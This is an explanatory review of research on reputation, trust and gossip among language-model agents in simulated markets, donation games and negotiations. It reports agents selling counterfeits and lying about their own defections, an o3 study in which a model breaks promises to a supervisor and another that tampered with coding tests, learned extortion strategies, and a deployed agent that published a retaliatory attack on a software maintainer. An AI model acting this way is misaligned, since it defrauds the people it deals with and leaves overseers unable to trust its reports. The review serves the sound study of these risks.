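Salehi-Abari and White designed the fifth model so that each fraud makes later good deals count for less and later frauds count for more. With one choice of settings, the con-man needs 4 honest deals to recover from its first fraud, 8 after the second and 15 after the third. An honest seller that makes occasional mistakes would also need more good deals to recover each time, so this model suits markets where buyers can reliably tell fraud from accident.

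### Stated plans and actual sales

The attackers in these experiments followed strategies written by researchers. Lei, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets*, tested whether language models would exploit the same openings without being told to. In their simulated online market, TruthMarketTwin, ten sellers and ten buyers, all running on GPT-4o, traded for ten rounds. They ran each version of the market five times.

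A good product cost $4 to make, sold for $8 and was worth $12 to a buyer. A poor one cost $2, sold for $3 and was worth $4. As in the example above, sellers therefore earned $4 on a good product, $6 on a poor one sold as good and $1 on a poor one sold honestly. A buyer who paid for a good product but received a poor one lost $4. Buyers saw how many positive and negative ratings each seller had. Sellers were told to maximise profit and that they could advertise any quality regardless of what they produced. From a certain round onward, they could also clear their record by re-entering the market.

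In every round, the researchers asked each seller one hypothetical question about each opening, offering an exploitative answer and an honest one. The sellers did not remember these questions afterward.

| Opening | Sellers choosing the exploitative answer |
|---|---|
| Final round | 100% |
| Re-entry | 63% |
| First rounds | 43% |
| Building a reputation to use later | 23% |
| Delayed ratings | 16% |

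The wording of the questions probably explains much of this pattern. The final-round question asked whether the seller would switch to low quality if the market were about to close and delete its reputation. Selling a poor product is dishonest only if the seller advertises it as good, although the alternative answer was to "remain Honest". The re-entry question told each seller that its past fraud had earned it many bad reviews, even if it had never cheated. The question about building a reputation asked whether sellers would cut prices to gain one quickly, which is a legitimate tactic and was impossible in this market because prices were fixed. Only the question about delayed ratings offered an answer that openly described acting dishonestly, and the fewest sellers chose it.

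The sellers did cheat, though. In runs with ratings alone, they listed an average of 132 counterfeits, about 26% of their listings, and re-entered the market 10.6 times. In the runs that Lei and colleagues used to test warrants, sellers with ratings alone sold 45.8 counterfeits, about 13% of sales. Because the two sets of runs differ so much, neither figure is a reliable estimate of how often GPT-4o cheats.

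Some evidence also suggests that the timing was strategic. When sellers listed counterfeits, they discussed deception in their written reasoning much more often in rounds 8 to 10 than earlier. Human sellers show a similar pattern. Lei and colleagues cite research on eBay that found negative feedback rose 44% before sellers left.

But this market was a poor test of whether agents build trust in order to exploit it, because a good reputation had no value there. Buyers had so much money that every listed product sold, whatever the seller's rating. Each seller could spend $18 per round, enough for four good products or nine poor ones. Passing off nine poor products as good would have earned a seller $54, compared with $16 for selling four good ones, with no loss of later business. Ten sellers doing this for ten rounds would have sold 900 counterfeits. The actual sellers cheated far less, perhaps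 because they had been told that a better rating might attract more buyers and so believed their ratings were worth protecting. The experiment is therefore only weak evidence that a language model builds trust in order to exploit it, though it is good evidence that one will cheat for profit without being told to.

### Warrants

In a second version of the market, sellers could attach a warrant to a product, staking $8 on the claim that its quality was good. A buyer could pay $1 to challenge the claim and received the stake if the claim was false. A seller that cheats and loses a challenge nets 6 − 8 = −2. If buyers challenge false claims with probability p, cheating with a warrant earns 6 − 8p on average, which is less than the 4 that an honest seller earns once p exceeds 1/4. The penalty falls in the same round as the fraud, so it works just as well at the end of the game.

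| Average per run | Ratings only | Ratings and warrants |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfeits sold | 45.8 | 14.0 |
| Genuine good products sold | 216.0 | 364.6 |
| Sellers' total profit | $1,234 | $1,625 |
| Buyers' total gain | $776 | $1,485 |

The fall in counterfeits is about three times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance, even with only five runs. Lei and colleagues add that warrants also reduced cheating in an earlier experiment with language-model sellers and human buyers.

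It is less clear how the warrants worked. The 14 remaining counterfeits earned their sellers $84, or $6 each, so the reported profits include no lost stakes. Those products may have carried no warrant, or buyers may not have challenged them. Sellers in this market could leave off the warrant and still sell the product. The improvement therefore came from how sellers responded to the offer of a warrant, not from penalties they had suffered. Their reasoning shifted from repairing damaged trust to choosing quality and advertising truthfully. A more strategic model might keep selling counterfeits without warrants. Buyers can prevent this by refusing claims of good quality that carry no warrant, and Lei and colleagues showed that honest, warranted selling is then an equilibrium.

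The researchers also posted messages to the sellers about financial trouble. The table gives the counterfeits sold per run.

| Message to sellers | Ratings only | Ratings and warrants |
|---|---|---|
| Higher platform fees | 7.4 | 0.0 |
| Price war | 9.8 | 8.0 |
| Urgent debt payment | 9.6 | 1.0 |

Warrants made little difference to cheating in the price war, though buyers and sellers both earned more with them. Lei and colleagues suggest that a price war squeezes profit margins and so makes honesty less rewarding. That would be a serious weakness in a real market, but prices in this one were fixed, and the message about a price war did not change anyone's margins. The number of counterfeits also varied a lot between runs, with a mean of 8.0 and a standard deviation of 7.8. Oddly, sellers cheated much less in all the runs with financial pressure than in those without it. They could also talk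 to one another in the pressure runs, so the effect of the pressure itself is uncertain.

### Sellers that do not need trust

GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models may plan better. In *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, Erlei and Meub (2026) used GPT-5.1 in a market for expert services, where only the seller knows what the customer needs. Four sellers competed for four customers over 16 rounds. Each customer was equally likely to have a small problem or a big one, and a solution was worth $10. A treatment that cost the seller $2 solved only small problems, and a $6 treatment solved both kinds. A dishonest seller could give everyone the cheap treatment and charge for the expensive one.

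When sellers had reputations, customers could recognise a seller that had failed them before, but could not see how it had treated others. Without reputations, sellers' labels changed every round, so customers could not recognise them. The table shows the share of big problems that sellers treated with the cheap option, which did not fix them. The figures for people come from an earlier experiment with nearly the same rules.

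| Sellers | Without reputation | With reputation |
|---|---|---|
| People | 73% | 64% |
| GPT-5.1, no stated goal | 99.8% | 87% |
| GPT-5.1, told to maximise its own payoff | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.1, told to care only about fairness | 2% | 5% |
| GPT-5.1, told to maximise the joint payoff | 6% | 3% |

The self-interested sellers never needed to build trust, because customers went back to sellers that had cheated them as long as prices were low. The four customers of these sellers earned a total of $55 over 16 rounds with reputation and $160 without it. They could have had $102 by staying out of the market. When sellers had no stated goal, customers earned more with reputation ($184) than without it ($103).

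Since everyone knew that the game would end after 16 rounds, theory predicts fraud throughout, so the sellers' behavior is not surprising. It is surprising that customers knew when a treatment had failed but still did not avoid the seller responsible. Buyers who ignore sellers' records remove the incentive to build trust and later exploit it, along with the incentive to be honest, so the absence of such exploitation in this kind of market is no reason to trust the sellers.

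The goal in the sellers' instructions mattered far more than reputation. Owners could in principle prevent most of this fraud by telling their agents to be fair, but they may have little reason to, because sellers told to maximise the joint payoff charged so little that they lost money on average when customers could not verify which treatment they had received.

### What training may teach

Reinforcement learners could in principle learn to milk their reputations if they could see their own records and knew how many rounds remained. The agents in the founding partner-choice experiment could not see their own records. In the ten-round example, an agent with both kinds of information would earn the most by cheating only at the end. Ratings that update slowly would make honesty less profitable and also harder to learn, because the agent would have to connect a fall in income with a fraud it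 had committed many rounds earlier.

Language models also go through reinforcement learning, usually with an automated grader. A model may learn to do what its developers want or whatever the grader rewards, and its behavior looks the same either way as long as the two agree. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, distinguished these possibilities by giving copies of the same model opposite beliefs. They trained one copy on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles, in which OpenAI's grader rewarded finishing a task at any cost while the company's leaders wanted honesty. For the other copy, they swapped the two preferences.

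The researchers compared versions of OpenAI's o3 from early and late in one training run, before any safety training. Each version faced a coding task in which it had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and could finish only by breaking that promise. The table gives the share of attempts in which each version broke its promise.

| | Believes the grader rewards completion | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
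|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version was therefore much more sensitive to what it thought the grader wanted. A second test, in which the model could falsify reports, gave a similar result, as did tests of harmless coding habits, such as choosing between single and double quotation marks. As training went on, the model increasingly sided with the grader over users, OpenAI's leaders and a fictional European law. Its choices between those other authorities changed much less, so it had not simply become more obedient to whatever the documents described.

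Training on a flawed score seems to strengthen this tendency. Højmark and colleagues also tested a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that had learned to pass coding tasks by tampering with the tests. Changing its beliefs about the grader shifted its coding style by 86 percentage points on average, compared with 33 for the original model.

A customer rating is also a score, so a model that had learned to seek high scores would probably keep an excellent record wherever ratings worked well, and might cheat where they were late, absent or easy to fool. This would look much like milking, even if the model had never planned a betrayal. However, the o3 results come from a single training run and mostly short programming tasks, and the models did not trade with anyone. A model acting as a seller might also treat its owner's profit as the main score and seek good ratings only as far as they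 raise it.

When Højmark and colleagues described a conflict between grader and user directly in the prompt, some models recognised it as a test and chose the answer they thought the evaluator wanted. Sellers in TruthMarketTwin may have done the same when asked hypothetically what they would do in the final round, which is another reason to be cautious about their answers. Researchers could learn more by using early and late versions of one model as sellers in a market where ratings affect sales, and comparing how often each cheats when a sale will go unrated.

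## Can agents' reports about one another be relied on?

Most of the experiments described so far gave agents accurate records. Outside the laboratory, a reporter may lie or make an honest mistake, such as blaming a seller for a courier's delay. Even a reporter that gets the facts right may mislead a reader who judges by a different standard, for example by condemning a refusal that the reader would excuse.

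### How one false report spreads

A single false report can cause refusals for as long as a donation game lasts. Suppose agents take turns as donor and recipient, everyone uses image scoring, and each agent's label depends on the latest report about it. All labels start good. A helps B, but B reports that A refused. C meets A next, sees the bad label and refuses. A truthfully reports this, so C gets a bad label and D refuses C. Meanwhile, A helps its next recipient and regains its good label. The bad label keeps passing from the refused agent to the agent that refused it. Every refusal looks justified and every report after B's is true, but the population loses one act of help per round, which is 4 points if b = 5 and c = 1.

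Under simple standing, C keeps its good label because it had a good reason to refuse A. The chain stops there, so the lie prevents only one act of help.

The difference between the rules grows when false reports keep coming. Suppose that a share e of all reports are wrong, in either direction, and that g is the share of agents with good labels. Under image scoring, a donor gets a good label if it meets a good recipient and the report is right, or if it meets a bad one and the report is wrong. The share of good labels therefore becomes

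g(1 − e) + (1 − g)e,

which stays constant only at g = 1/2. Cooperation drifts down to 50% however rare the errors are, and fewer errors only slow the decline. If all the false reports are accusations, the second term disappears and g shrinks towards zero. With 1% of helpful acts misreported, 37% of agents have good labels after 100 rounds of reports. Under simple standing, every donor that follows the rule deserves a good label, so the share stays at 1 − e when errors go in both directions.

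False praise is less harmful than false blame, and can even help. In their model of three-player games, Wei and colleagues found that some otherwise successful norms fail if too few agents have good reputations. Agents with bad reputations then can't find the partners they need to redeem themselves, and nearly everybody ends up with a bad reputation. The population could recover when mistaken blame was not much more common than mistaken praise, because some agents got good reputations they hadn't earned.

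Unlike honest errors, which affect agents more or less at random, lies can be aimed at chosen targets. Gaur, Sharma and Bedi (2012) argued in *A Dynamic Model for Sharing Reputation of Sellers among Buyers* that colluding raters do much more damage than careless individuals, whose unfairly high and low ratings partly cancel out. Security researchers call it ballot stuffing when colluders praise one another and bad-mouthing when they smear a rival together.

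### Liars among language models

Zhu and colleagues tested their gossip system, ALIGN, against three kinds of dishonest conduct. In the first, an agent always defected and never gossiped, and reasoning models criticised it in 92% of their encounters with it. This agent told no lies, so the test shows only that true reports can isolate a defector.

A harder test used two colluding liars, which praised each other and smeared all the other agents. With most models, the liars earned less than the others. But the game may have given them few chances to mislead anyone. If each pair of agents met once, as in the main experiment, the two could exchange only one piece of praise and send about seven smears among 36 messages. One or two attackers following a fixed script are also a mild threat compared with the thousands of false identities that an owner could create in an open market.

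According to Zhu and colleagues, ALIGN resists false reports because agents check the public log against their own experience. An agent that has received help from a donor can recognise a smear against that donor. It also knows how it treated its own recipients, so it can tell which of them lied about it. But no two agents met twice, so a donor never had first-hand knowledge of the recipient it was deciding whether to help. It could only judge how far to trust the agents that had reported on that recipient. In the first round it had no experience on which to base that judgement, and a newcomer to an established market would be in the same position.

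In the third test, donors could publish reports on their own conduct alongside the recipients' messages. The table compares cooperation in this test with cooperation in the main experiment and gives the share of self-reports that were true.

| | Cooperation, recipients report | Cooperation, donors report too | True self-reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o Mini | 99% | 92% | 91% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, chat mode | 94% | 73% | 88% |
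| Llama 4 Maverick | 94% | 15% | 15% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 60% | 71% | 90% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, reasoning mode | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| o4-mini | 98% | 94% | 97% |
| Kimi-K2-Instruct | 73% | 22% | 49% |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 69% | 0% | 36% |

Under these conditions, average cooperation fell from 86% to 58%, and in three models it collapsed. Zhu and colleagues conclude that gossip still promotes cooperation in most models, which is true compared with having no gossip. Llama's rate of honesty matches its rate of cooperation, which suggests that it denied nearly every defection. In the first round, one Qwen agent reasoned that the recipient would report its defection truthfully, but that later readers would be unsure which of the two to believe because neither had a track record. DeepSeek's reasoning mode and o4-mini expected the recipient's report to count against them, so they mostly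 cooperated and told the truth.

Some agents also sent false messages in games with no attacker. A Gemini agent thanked a donor for cooperating when the donor had just refused to help it. A Qwen agent condemned a donor that had helped it and urged others to withhold cooperation. Neither agent had anything obvious to gain, so these messages look more like mistakes than lies. A market that relies on reports from weaker models would need to allow for both mistakes and lies.

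### When honest judges disagree

Models can also disagree about conduct given the same facts. Pires, Samson and colleagues (2025), in *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation*, asked 21 models to judge people who had helped or refused someone with a good or bad reputation. They varied the names, wording and circumstances to produce 43,200 prompts. All the models except Llama 2 7B generally approved of helping people with good reputations and disapproved of refusing them.

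The models differed over recipients with bad reputations. Most approved of helping them but varied in how they judged a refusal, so they fell between image scoring and simple standing. Newer and larger models tended to be nearer simple standing. Llama 3.3 70B came close to stern judging, while Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 8B leaned partly towards "shunning", which condemns a donor for either helping or refusing such a recipient. Grok 2 and Gemini 1.5 Pro followed no consistent rule.

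Pires and colleagues then simulated populations of 100 that adopted each rule, with a benefit five times the cost and a 1% error rate. Everyone had the same opinion of each agent.

| Rule | Helping a bad recipient | Refusing a bad recipient | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stern judging | bad | good | 96% |
| Simple standing | good | good | 75% |
| Image scoring | good | bad | 51% |
| Shunning | bad | bad | 24% |

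Llama 3.3's rule was the best of those tested when opinions were shared, but it produced almost no cooperation when agents formed their own opinions. Claude 3.5 Haiku, whose judgements were close to image scoring, still supported a moderate amount of cooperation. Image scoring ignores the recipient's reputation, so observers who disagree about the recipient can still agree about the donor.

These results apply to populations in which every agent consults the same model, and Pires and colleagues left mixtures of models to later work. The judging rules suggest that in a mixed population, disagreements would spread. Suppose half the agents use image scoring and half use stern judging, and A must decide whether to help D, whom everyone considers bad. If A helps, the stern judges condemn it. If A refuses, the image scorers do. Since A loses its good reputation with half the population either way,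 it has no reputational reason to help and does better by refusing. An image scorer then refuses to help A, and the stern judges, who think A was right to refuse D, condemn that image scorer. The disagreement now affects an agent that never dealt with D. Better evidence would not end it, because both groups already have the facts right.

Most of the models did something closer to a mixture of image scoring and simple standing. Under that mixture, A can safely help D because both rules approve of it. But A then gives up some of its own payoff to help a defector, and D has less reason to start cooperating.

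A single model's judgements can also be inconsistent. They changed with the gender and apparent origin of the names in the prompt, and changed more with the circumstances described, so two copies of a model might judge the same act differently if the reports of it were worded differently. Telling models that their goal was to maximise cooperation made their judgements more alike, but moved them towards image scoring.

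Gossip can reduce disagreement. In Pires and colleagues' model, an agent that hears gossip adopts another agent's opinions. If each agent does this once on average, disagreement falls by 63%. But agents in this model pass on only honest opinions, and copying would spread a lie just as effectively. A market operator could instead publish one assessment rule for everyone to apply, but it would then be deciding for its customers what counts as good conduct.

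### Weighing and filtering reports

Designers of online markets have worked on unfair ratings for more than two decades, and one of their defences is to weight each source by its past accuracy. A typical method uses the (good + 1) / (total + 2) score that the con-man exploited, but multiplies each rating by a weight between 0 and 1 that measures trust in the buyer who gave it. Zhang showed that the score depends heavily on how well the weights separate honest buyers from dishonest ones. Suppose 14 dishonest buyers give an honest seller bad ratings and 6 honest buyers give it good ones. If the dishonest buyers have a weight of 0.4 and the honest ones 0.6, the seller scores only 0.41. With weights of 0.1 and 0.9, it scores 0.73. The system needs a history of each buyer's ratings to set weights this far apart, so this defence is weakest when a market is new.

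Another defence is to filter out suspicious ratings. Zhang tested two filtering methods and two weighting methods in a simulated market with 20 buyers. BRS discards ratings that conflict with the majority's. iCLUB groups buyers with similar ratings and keeps the ratings that resemble the user's own, but may fall back on the majority if the user has too little experience. TRAVOS weights sources by their past accuracy and assumes they behave consistently. Personalized compares a source's ratings with the user's own where it can, and otherwise with the majority's.

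In the table, a score of 1 means that honest buyers always chose an honest seller over its dishonest rival, and −1 means that they always chose the rival. Random variation can push a score slightly above 1.

| Attack | BRS | iCLUB | TRAVOS | Personalized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 buyers always lie | 0.84 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| 6 rate honestly at first, then lie | 0.87 | 0.98 | 0.88 | 1.01 |
| 6 lie under a new name each day | −0.48 | 0.81 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
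| 14 always lie | −0.98 | −0.09 | 0.66 | 0.84 |
| 14 rate honestly at first, then lie | −0.63 | 0.95 | −0.60 | 0.67 |
| 14 lie under a new name each day | −0.60 | −0.16 | −1.00 | −1.00 |

No single method withstood all six attacks. BRS failed even against a minority of liars if they kept changing names, because it came to treat the honest buyers as outliers. An honest buyer with dozens of consistent ratings conflicts with a mixed average, whereas a single rating from a new account is compatible with almost anything. Most combined methods that weighted sources before filtering them withstood every attack. However, the attackers followed fixed strategies, and an adaptive one might find new weaknesses.

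Gaur and colleagues objected to filters based on the average opinion because the truth may lie at one end of a small set of ratings. Their own filter drops opinions that differ too much from the buyer's personal experience. This assumes that the buyer has relevant experience and that the seller still behaves as it did before. A seller that earns a good reputation and then starts cheating breaks the second assumption. The first victim's report conflicts with other buyers' experience, so a filter of this kind may discard the earliest warning and label the victim dishonest.

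Agents can also discount a report according to the reporter's likely motive. *What Matters Most in Supporting Cooperation* (2023) describes a simulation of 200 agents that initially cooperated about half the time. In one version, all of them reported that their partners had defected, whatever those partners had done. Cooperation disappeared if listeners believed these reports. It also disappeared if listeners recognised malicious gossips and refused to cooperate with them, since this punished agents that may have been good partners. Cooperation stayed at its original level when listeners kept two reputations for each agent, one as a partner and one as a source, and merely ignored reports from sources they distrusted.

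That result depended on listeners recognising malice every time, and the model includes no explanation of how they would do so. Language-model agents have some clues, such as whether the reporter competes with its target. But a competitor's complaint may be true, and a clever liar would have an agent with no visible interest make the accusation. Separating the two reputations is easier to put into practice. In RepuNet, the listener considered the speaker's overall reputation when judging gossip, so it could ignore true warnings from agents that are poor partners.

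### Who gains from telling the truth?

All these defences depend on honest reports, but agents often gain nothing by reporting honestly. In ALIGN's donation game, a recipient never meets the same donor again, so a warning mainly protects others. Sending a message doesn't reduce the recipient's payoff, so a self-interested recipient has no reason to withhold it and little reason to make it accurate. If sending it reduced the payoff even slightly, staying silent could be the better choice. The experiment could not test this because the instructions required every recipient to send a message.

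The recipients saw more value in reporting. One DeepSeek agent reasoned that criticism would deter future defection and so increase its own long-run payoff. That may be plausible among nine agents, but in a market with thousands, one complaint has almost no effect on general honesty. Even when messages were free, agents were often mild. When their partners defected in Zhu and colleagues' version of the prisoner's dilemma, reasoning models chose a negative tone 43% of the time and chat models 38%. Some of the other messages may still have stated the facts neutrally.

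A seller that lies about a rival can win the rival's customers. Unless somebody rewards honesty, the agents with the strongest reason to report may be those with a reason to lie. Gaur and colleagues proposed giving advisers a separate reputation that rises when they give honest advice, and rises more when the purchase is large. Advice from advisers with higher reputations then carries more weight. This reward is useful to an adviser only if it benefits from being believed, and an adviser could also build influence through honest advice and later sell a false recommendation. Paying money for reports would attract more of them, but the payment would have to depend on accuracy, which again requires a way to check the reports.

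Honest reporters may also face retaliation. When both sides of a deal review each other, a seller can answer a true complaint with a false one. A platform can make this harder by publishing both reviews at the same time, but it has less control over what an agent publishes elsewhere.

### A deployed agent's attack on a person

In February 2026 an AI agent, apparently running on software called OpenClaw, offered a small improvement to matplotlib, a widely used charting library (Willison, 2026). Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain the library, rejected it. The task was open only to human contributors, according to PC Gamer's *A human software engineer rejected an AI agent's code change request*. The agent then retaliated by publishing a blog post that named Shambaugh and accused him of prejudice and "gatekeeping".

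The agent had the central fact roughly right, since Shambaugh did reject the code because an AI had submitted it. The post was damaging because it presented his decision as discrimination rather than the application of a rule. Checking the project's records would confirm the rejection but not settle whether it was fair. Shambaugh's main worry, quoted in jmason (2026), was that another agent that found the post might not ask him about it or look up the original exchange, as a person probably would.

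The news site Ars Technica covered the incident and attributed quotations to Shambaugh that he had never written. Shambaugh recounts in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that the site admitted AI had fabricated them. He suspected that a chatbot had invented them because his blog blocked it from reading the original. If so, a hostile report had led to an honest error within days, and a later reader who checked the two sources against each other would have been comparing two unreliable accounts.

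It is unclear how far the agent acted on its own. 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* warns that people often exaggerate what such agents do independently. Shambaugh reports in a later post, copied on the Longterm Wiki, that the agent's operator came forward anonymously and described the project as a social experiment. The operator had left the agent running for six days after the attack. Because the operator stayed anonymous and could discard the agent's accounts, neither had much reputation to lose by publishing the accusation.

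## Do results from prisoner's dilemmas carry over to coercive bargaining?

In a prisoner's dilemma, refusing to cooperate with an exploiter makes an agent better off immediately, whereas refusing a coercer's demand makes it worse off. Bargaining theory therefore suggests that a record of carrying out threats can help a coercer. None of the studies examined here tests this directly with learned agents. They show that such agents can learn to extort, and that a learning method that leads to cooperation in one game can lead to very bad outcomes in another.

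### Extortion in the prisoner's dilemma

Press and Dyson (2012) proved in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent* that one player can extort another even in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Suppose mutual cooperation gives each player 3 points and mutual defection gives each 1, while a player who exploits a cooperator gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. Suppose also that player X's strategy depends only on the previous round.

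| Previous round | Probability that X cooperates |
|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 11/13 |
| X cooperated, Y defected | 1/2 |
| X defected, Y cooperated | 7/26 |
| Both defected | 0 |

If Y always cooperates, X cooperates in a share z of rounds, where z = (11/13)z + (7/26)(1 − z). This gives z = 7/11. X therefore earns 3 × 7/11 + 5 × 4/11 = 3.73 per round, and Y earns 3 × 7/11 = 1.91. If Y always defects, X soon does the same and both earn 1. Press and Dyson chose the probabilities so that, whatever Y does, the long-run averages satisfy

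X's score − 1 = 3 × (Y's score − 1).

Y can raise its own score only by raising X's three times as much. Y's best reply to X's fixed strategy is to cooperate every time, although X exploits it in more than a third of the rounds.

Refusing lowers Y's payoff by 0.91 per round and X's by 2.73, so Y has some leverage if X might change its strategy. Press and Dyson argued that the players are then in an ultimatum game. But if X's strategy is fixed, Y gains nothing by refusing. A program can easily have a fixed strategy. *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* reports that an extortionate program earned more from human subjects than a generous one did when the game was long and people knew they were playing a computer.

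Two players that both use X's strategy each earn only 1, because no other payoffs satisfy both of their equations. *Evolutionary instability of Zero Determinant strategies demonstrates that winning isn't everything* (2012) found that extortionate strategies are unstable and evolve into less coercive ones, but can survive if their users recognise one another. Recognisable identities may therefore help extorters as well as their victims.

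### Learners that discover extortion

Press and Dyson found their strategy with algebra. *Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (Lu, Willi and colleagues, 2022) showed that an agent can learn it from rewards. An ordinary "naive" learner adjusts its strategy as if its opponent's were fixed. The study's M-FOS agents learned over a long series of games how their own play changed what their opponents learned next, which researchers call opponent shaping.

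In the prisoner's dilemma used to test M-FOS, each player received −1 for mutual cooperation and −2 for mutual defection. Against an opponent that always switched to the best reply, M-FOS scored −0.71 with a strategy close to Press and Dyson's extortion strategy. It exploited naive learners even more, averaging −0.51 while they averaged −2.14, which is worse than the −2 they would have received from mutual defection. Against these learners, M-FOS played tit for tat until they cooperated, then alternated between extortion and plain defection.

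Lu and colleagues also used the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other. If only one swerves, that driver loses 1 and the other gains 1. If both swerve, each gets 0, and if neither does, each loses 100. Chicken is closer to coercive bargaining than the prisoner's dilemma, because an agent does better by giving in to an opponent that is committed to going straight.

The table shows average payoffs per round. LOLA is an earlier shaping method that anticipates only its opponent's next learning step.

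| | Prisoner's dilemma | Chicken |
|---|---|---|
| Two naive learners | −1.98 each | 0.00 each |
| Two LOLA agents | −1.09 each | −85.96 each |
| Two M-FOS agents | −1.01 each | −0.01 each |
| M-FOS against a naive learner | −0.51 and −2.14 | 0.97 and −1.03 |
| LOLA against a naive learner | −1.30 and −1.52 | 0.94 and −0.97 |

Two LOLA agents came close to full cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, but in Chicken they crashed about 86% of the time. LOLA had learned to go straight, which makes most learners swerve, and it did the same against another LOLA agent. This is strong evidence that success in a prisoner's dilemma does not guarantee success in a game of threats. But two M-FOS agents avoided crashing, so the outcome depends on how the agents learn. Their average payoff was near zero, but they may not have treated each other equally, because an agent that always goes straight and one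 that always swerves also average zero.

Committing first was valuable in Chicken. M-FOS scored −0.94 to LOLA's 0.87 when it had to begin with a random strategy. When it could also learn its opening strategy, it scored 0.5 and LOLA scored −1.5.

Language models can learn to shape opponents as well. In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) used reinforcement learning to train copies of a small model, Gemma 2 2B, and found that a shaper could steer a naive learner into exploitable behavior in both games. They trained the shaper to do this, so the result is weak evidence about what a commercial model would do when prompted to negotiate. *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games* (2023) reports extortion-like strategies in a game where agents move around a grid collecting coins, so the behavior is not limited to two-move games.

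### How mutual extortion can turn into cooperation

Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*, studied why two extorters may end up cooperating. An extorter rewards its opponent for cooperating more. When two extorters keep learning against each other, each responds to the other's pressure, and both become more cooperative. But populations made up only of extorters never escaped mutual defection. The extorters also needed to train against naive learners, because the chance to extort a naive learner first gives them a reason to stop defecting.

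One of the games was a two-player version of Clean Up in which agents could temporarily freeze each other, the closest these experiments came to a harmful threat. Shapers got naive learners to attack less and do more of the cleaning. When shapers played each other, they attacked less and shared the cleaning more evenly. Attacks could therefore give way to cooperation, but this was a game in which both sides gained from keeping the river clean.

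Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, got agents to cooperate with a simpler method. The agents read the whole history of a 100-round prisoner's dilemma and adapted during play, much as a language model adapts to a conversation. They played half their training games against other learners and half against randomly chosen simple strategies. The agents learned to cooperate, but defected if training included no simple strategies or if they were told at the start whom they were facing.

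The last result raises a problem for reputation systems, because they tell agents whom they are facing. Weis and colleagues explain that an agent with this information does not need to work out its opponent's strategy during the game, so the opponent has less opportunity to influence it. However, the information did not include how the opponent had treated others, and no third party could use it to punish anyone. The experiment shows that more information can block one route to cooperation, but it does not show that public records are harmful.

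None of these agents could leave an extorter. If they could, Press and Dyson's strategy would probably do badly, because it defects in 36% of rounds even against a partner that always cooperates, and partners would see those defections and could leave. A coercive bargainer whose victims always give in would never have to carry out its threats, so partners would see no such warning.

### A saboteur at the negotiating table

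Recognising a harmful agent is also less useful if the other agents don't know how to respond. Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* using TASMAN, a series of negotiations among language-model agents.

Five parties, including a company, a transport department and a privacy group, negotiated over a project with five issues. Each issue had four options, so there were 1,024 possible deals. Every party had private scores for the options and a private minimum, below which it was better off without a deal. The parties took turns proposing a complete deal, and the others voted. A deal needed four of the five votes, including the proposer's own. If none passed within 15 rounds, the negotiation failed.

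One party was a saboteur that secretly wanted no agreement and had to give plausible reasons for its votes. Each game had seven to ten deals that met every honest party's minimum, and the honest parties could pass any of them without the saboteur. Two honest parties in the main version, and one in the second, were hard bargainers, told to hold out for more than their minimum until the others seemed unlikely to offer more.

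The same parties played 20 games in a row, and the researchers repeated each series ten times. After every game, each agent privately gave each of the others a trust score between 0 and 1. It couldn't see transcripts of earlier games, so these scores were its only memory of them. The researchers compared three ways of producing the scores:

- The agent counted good and bad acts, and a program turned the counts into a score, giving older acts less weight.
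- The agent followed a rubric that measured, for example, how often a party had cast a decisive vote against a deal.
- The agent chose its own criteria.

Sarker and colleagues focused on reasoning versions of Grok 4.1 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash because the other models either agreed almost every time or often accepted deals below their minimum. By the fifth game of the main version, 82.5–100% of assessments gave the saboteur a lower score than every honest party. Agreement was much harder to improve. The ranges in the table cover the three scoring methods.

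| | No scores | Scores only | Scores and instructions | Random scores and instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok, two hard bargainers | 41.5% | 41–46.5% | 50.5–53.5% | 46.5% |
| Grok, one hard bargainer | 45.5% | 35.5–45% | 58–68.5% | 55.5% |
| Gemini, two hard bargainers | 47% | 47–53% | 45–50.5% | 46.5% |
| Gemini, one hard bargainer | 36.5% | 43–48.5% | 42.5–52.5% | 33.5% |

Without instructions, no set of scores raised agreement by a statistically significant amount. Telling the agents how to interpret the scores and use them in proposals and votes raised agreement by up to 23 percentage points for Grok and 16 for Gemini, both with one hard bargainer. With two hard bargainers, agreement did not rise significantly for Gemini, even though its scores were often more accurate than Grok's.

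To check whether the instructions helped only by producing better scores, the researchers took the scores Grok had formed without instructions and gave them to Grok agents that had the instructions. With one hard bargainer, agreement still rose by 16.5 to 30.5 points, so the original scores were already good enough to support more agreement. Sarker and colleagues call the loss from using scores badly the trust–agreement gap, which is the highest agreement rate a model could reach with its scores, under any instructions, minus the rate it actually reached. Nobody can try every instruction, so these gains are a lower bound on the gap. As in CoopEval, the models had useful information about their partners but needed a rule for acting on it.

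### Why the hard bargainers kept refusing

The hard bargainers were the main obstacle. Without trust scores, they rejected 67–81% of the proposals that offered them more than their minimum. Trust scores alone hardly changed Grok's rejection rate, while scores with instructions lowered it by 3 to 9 percentage points.

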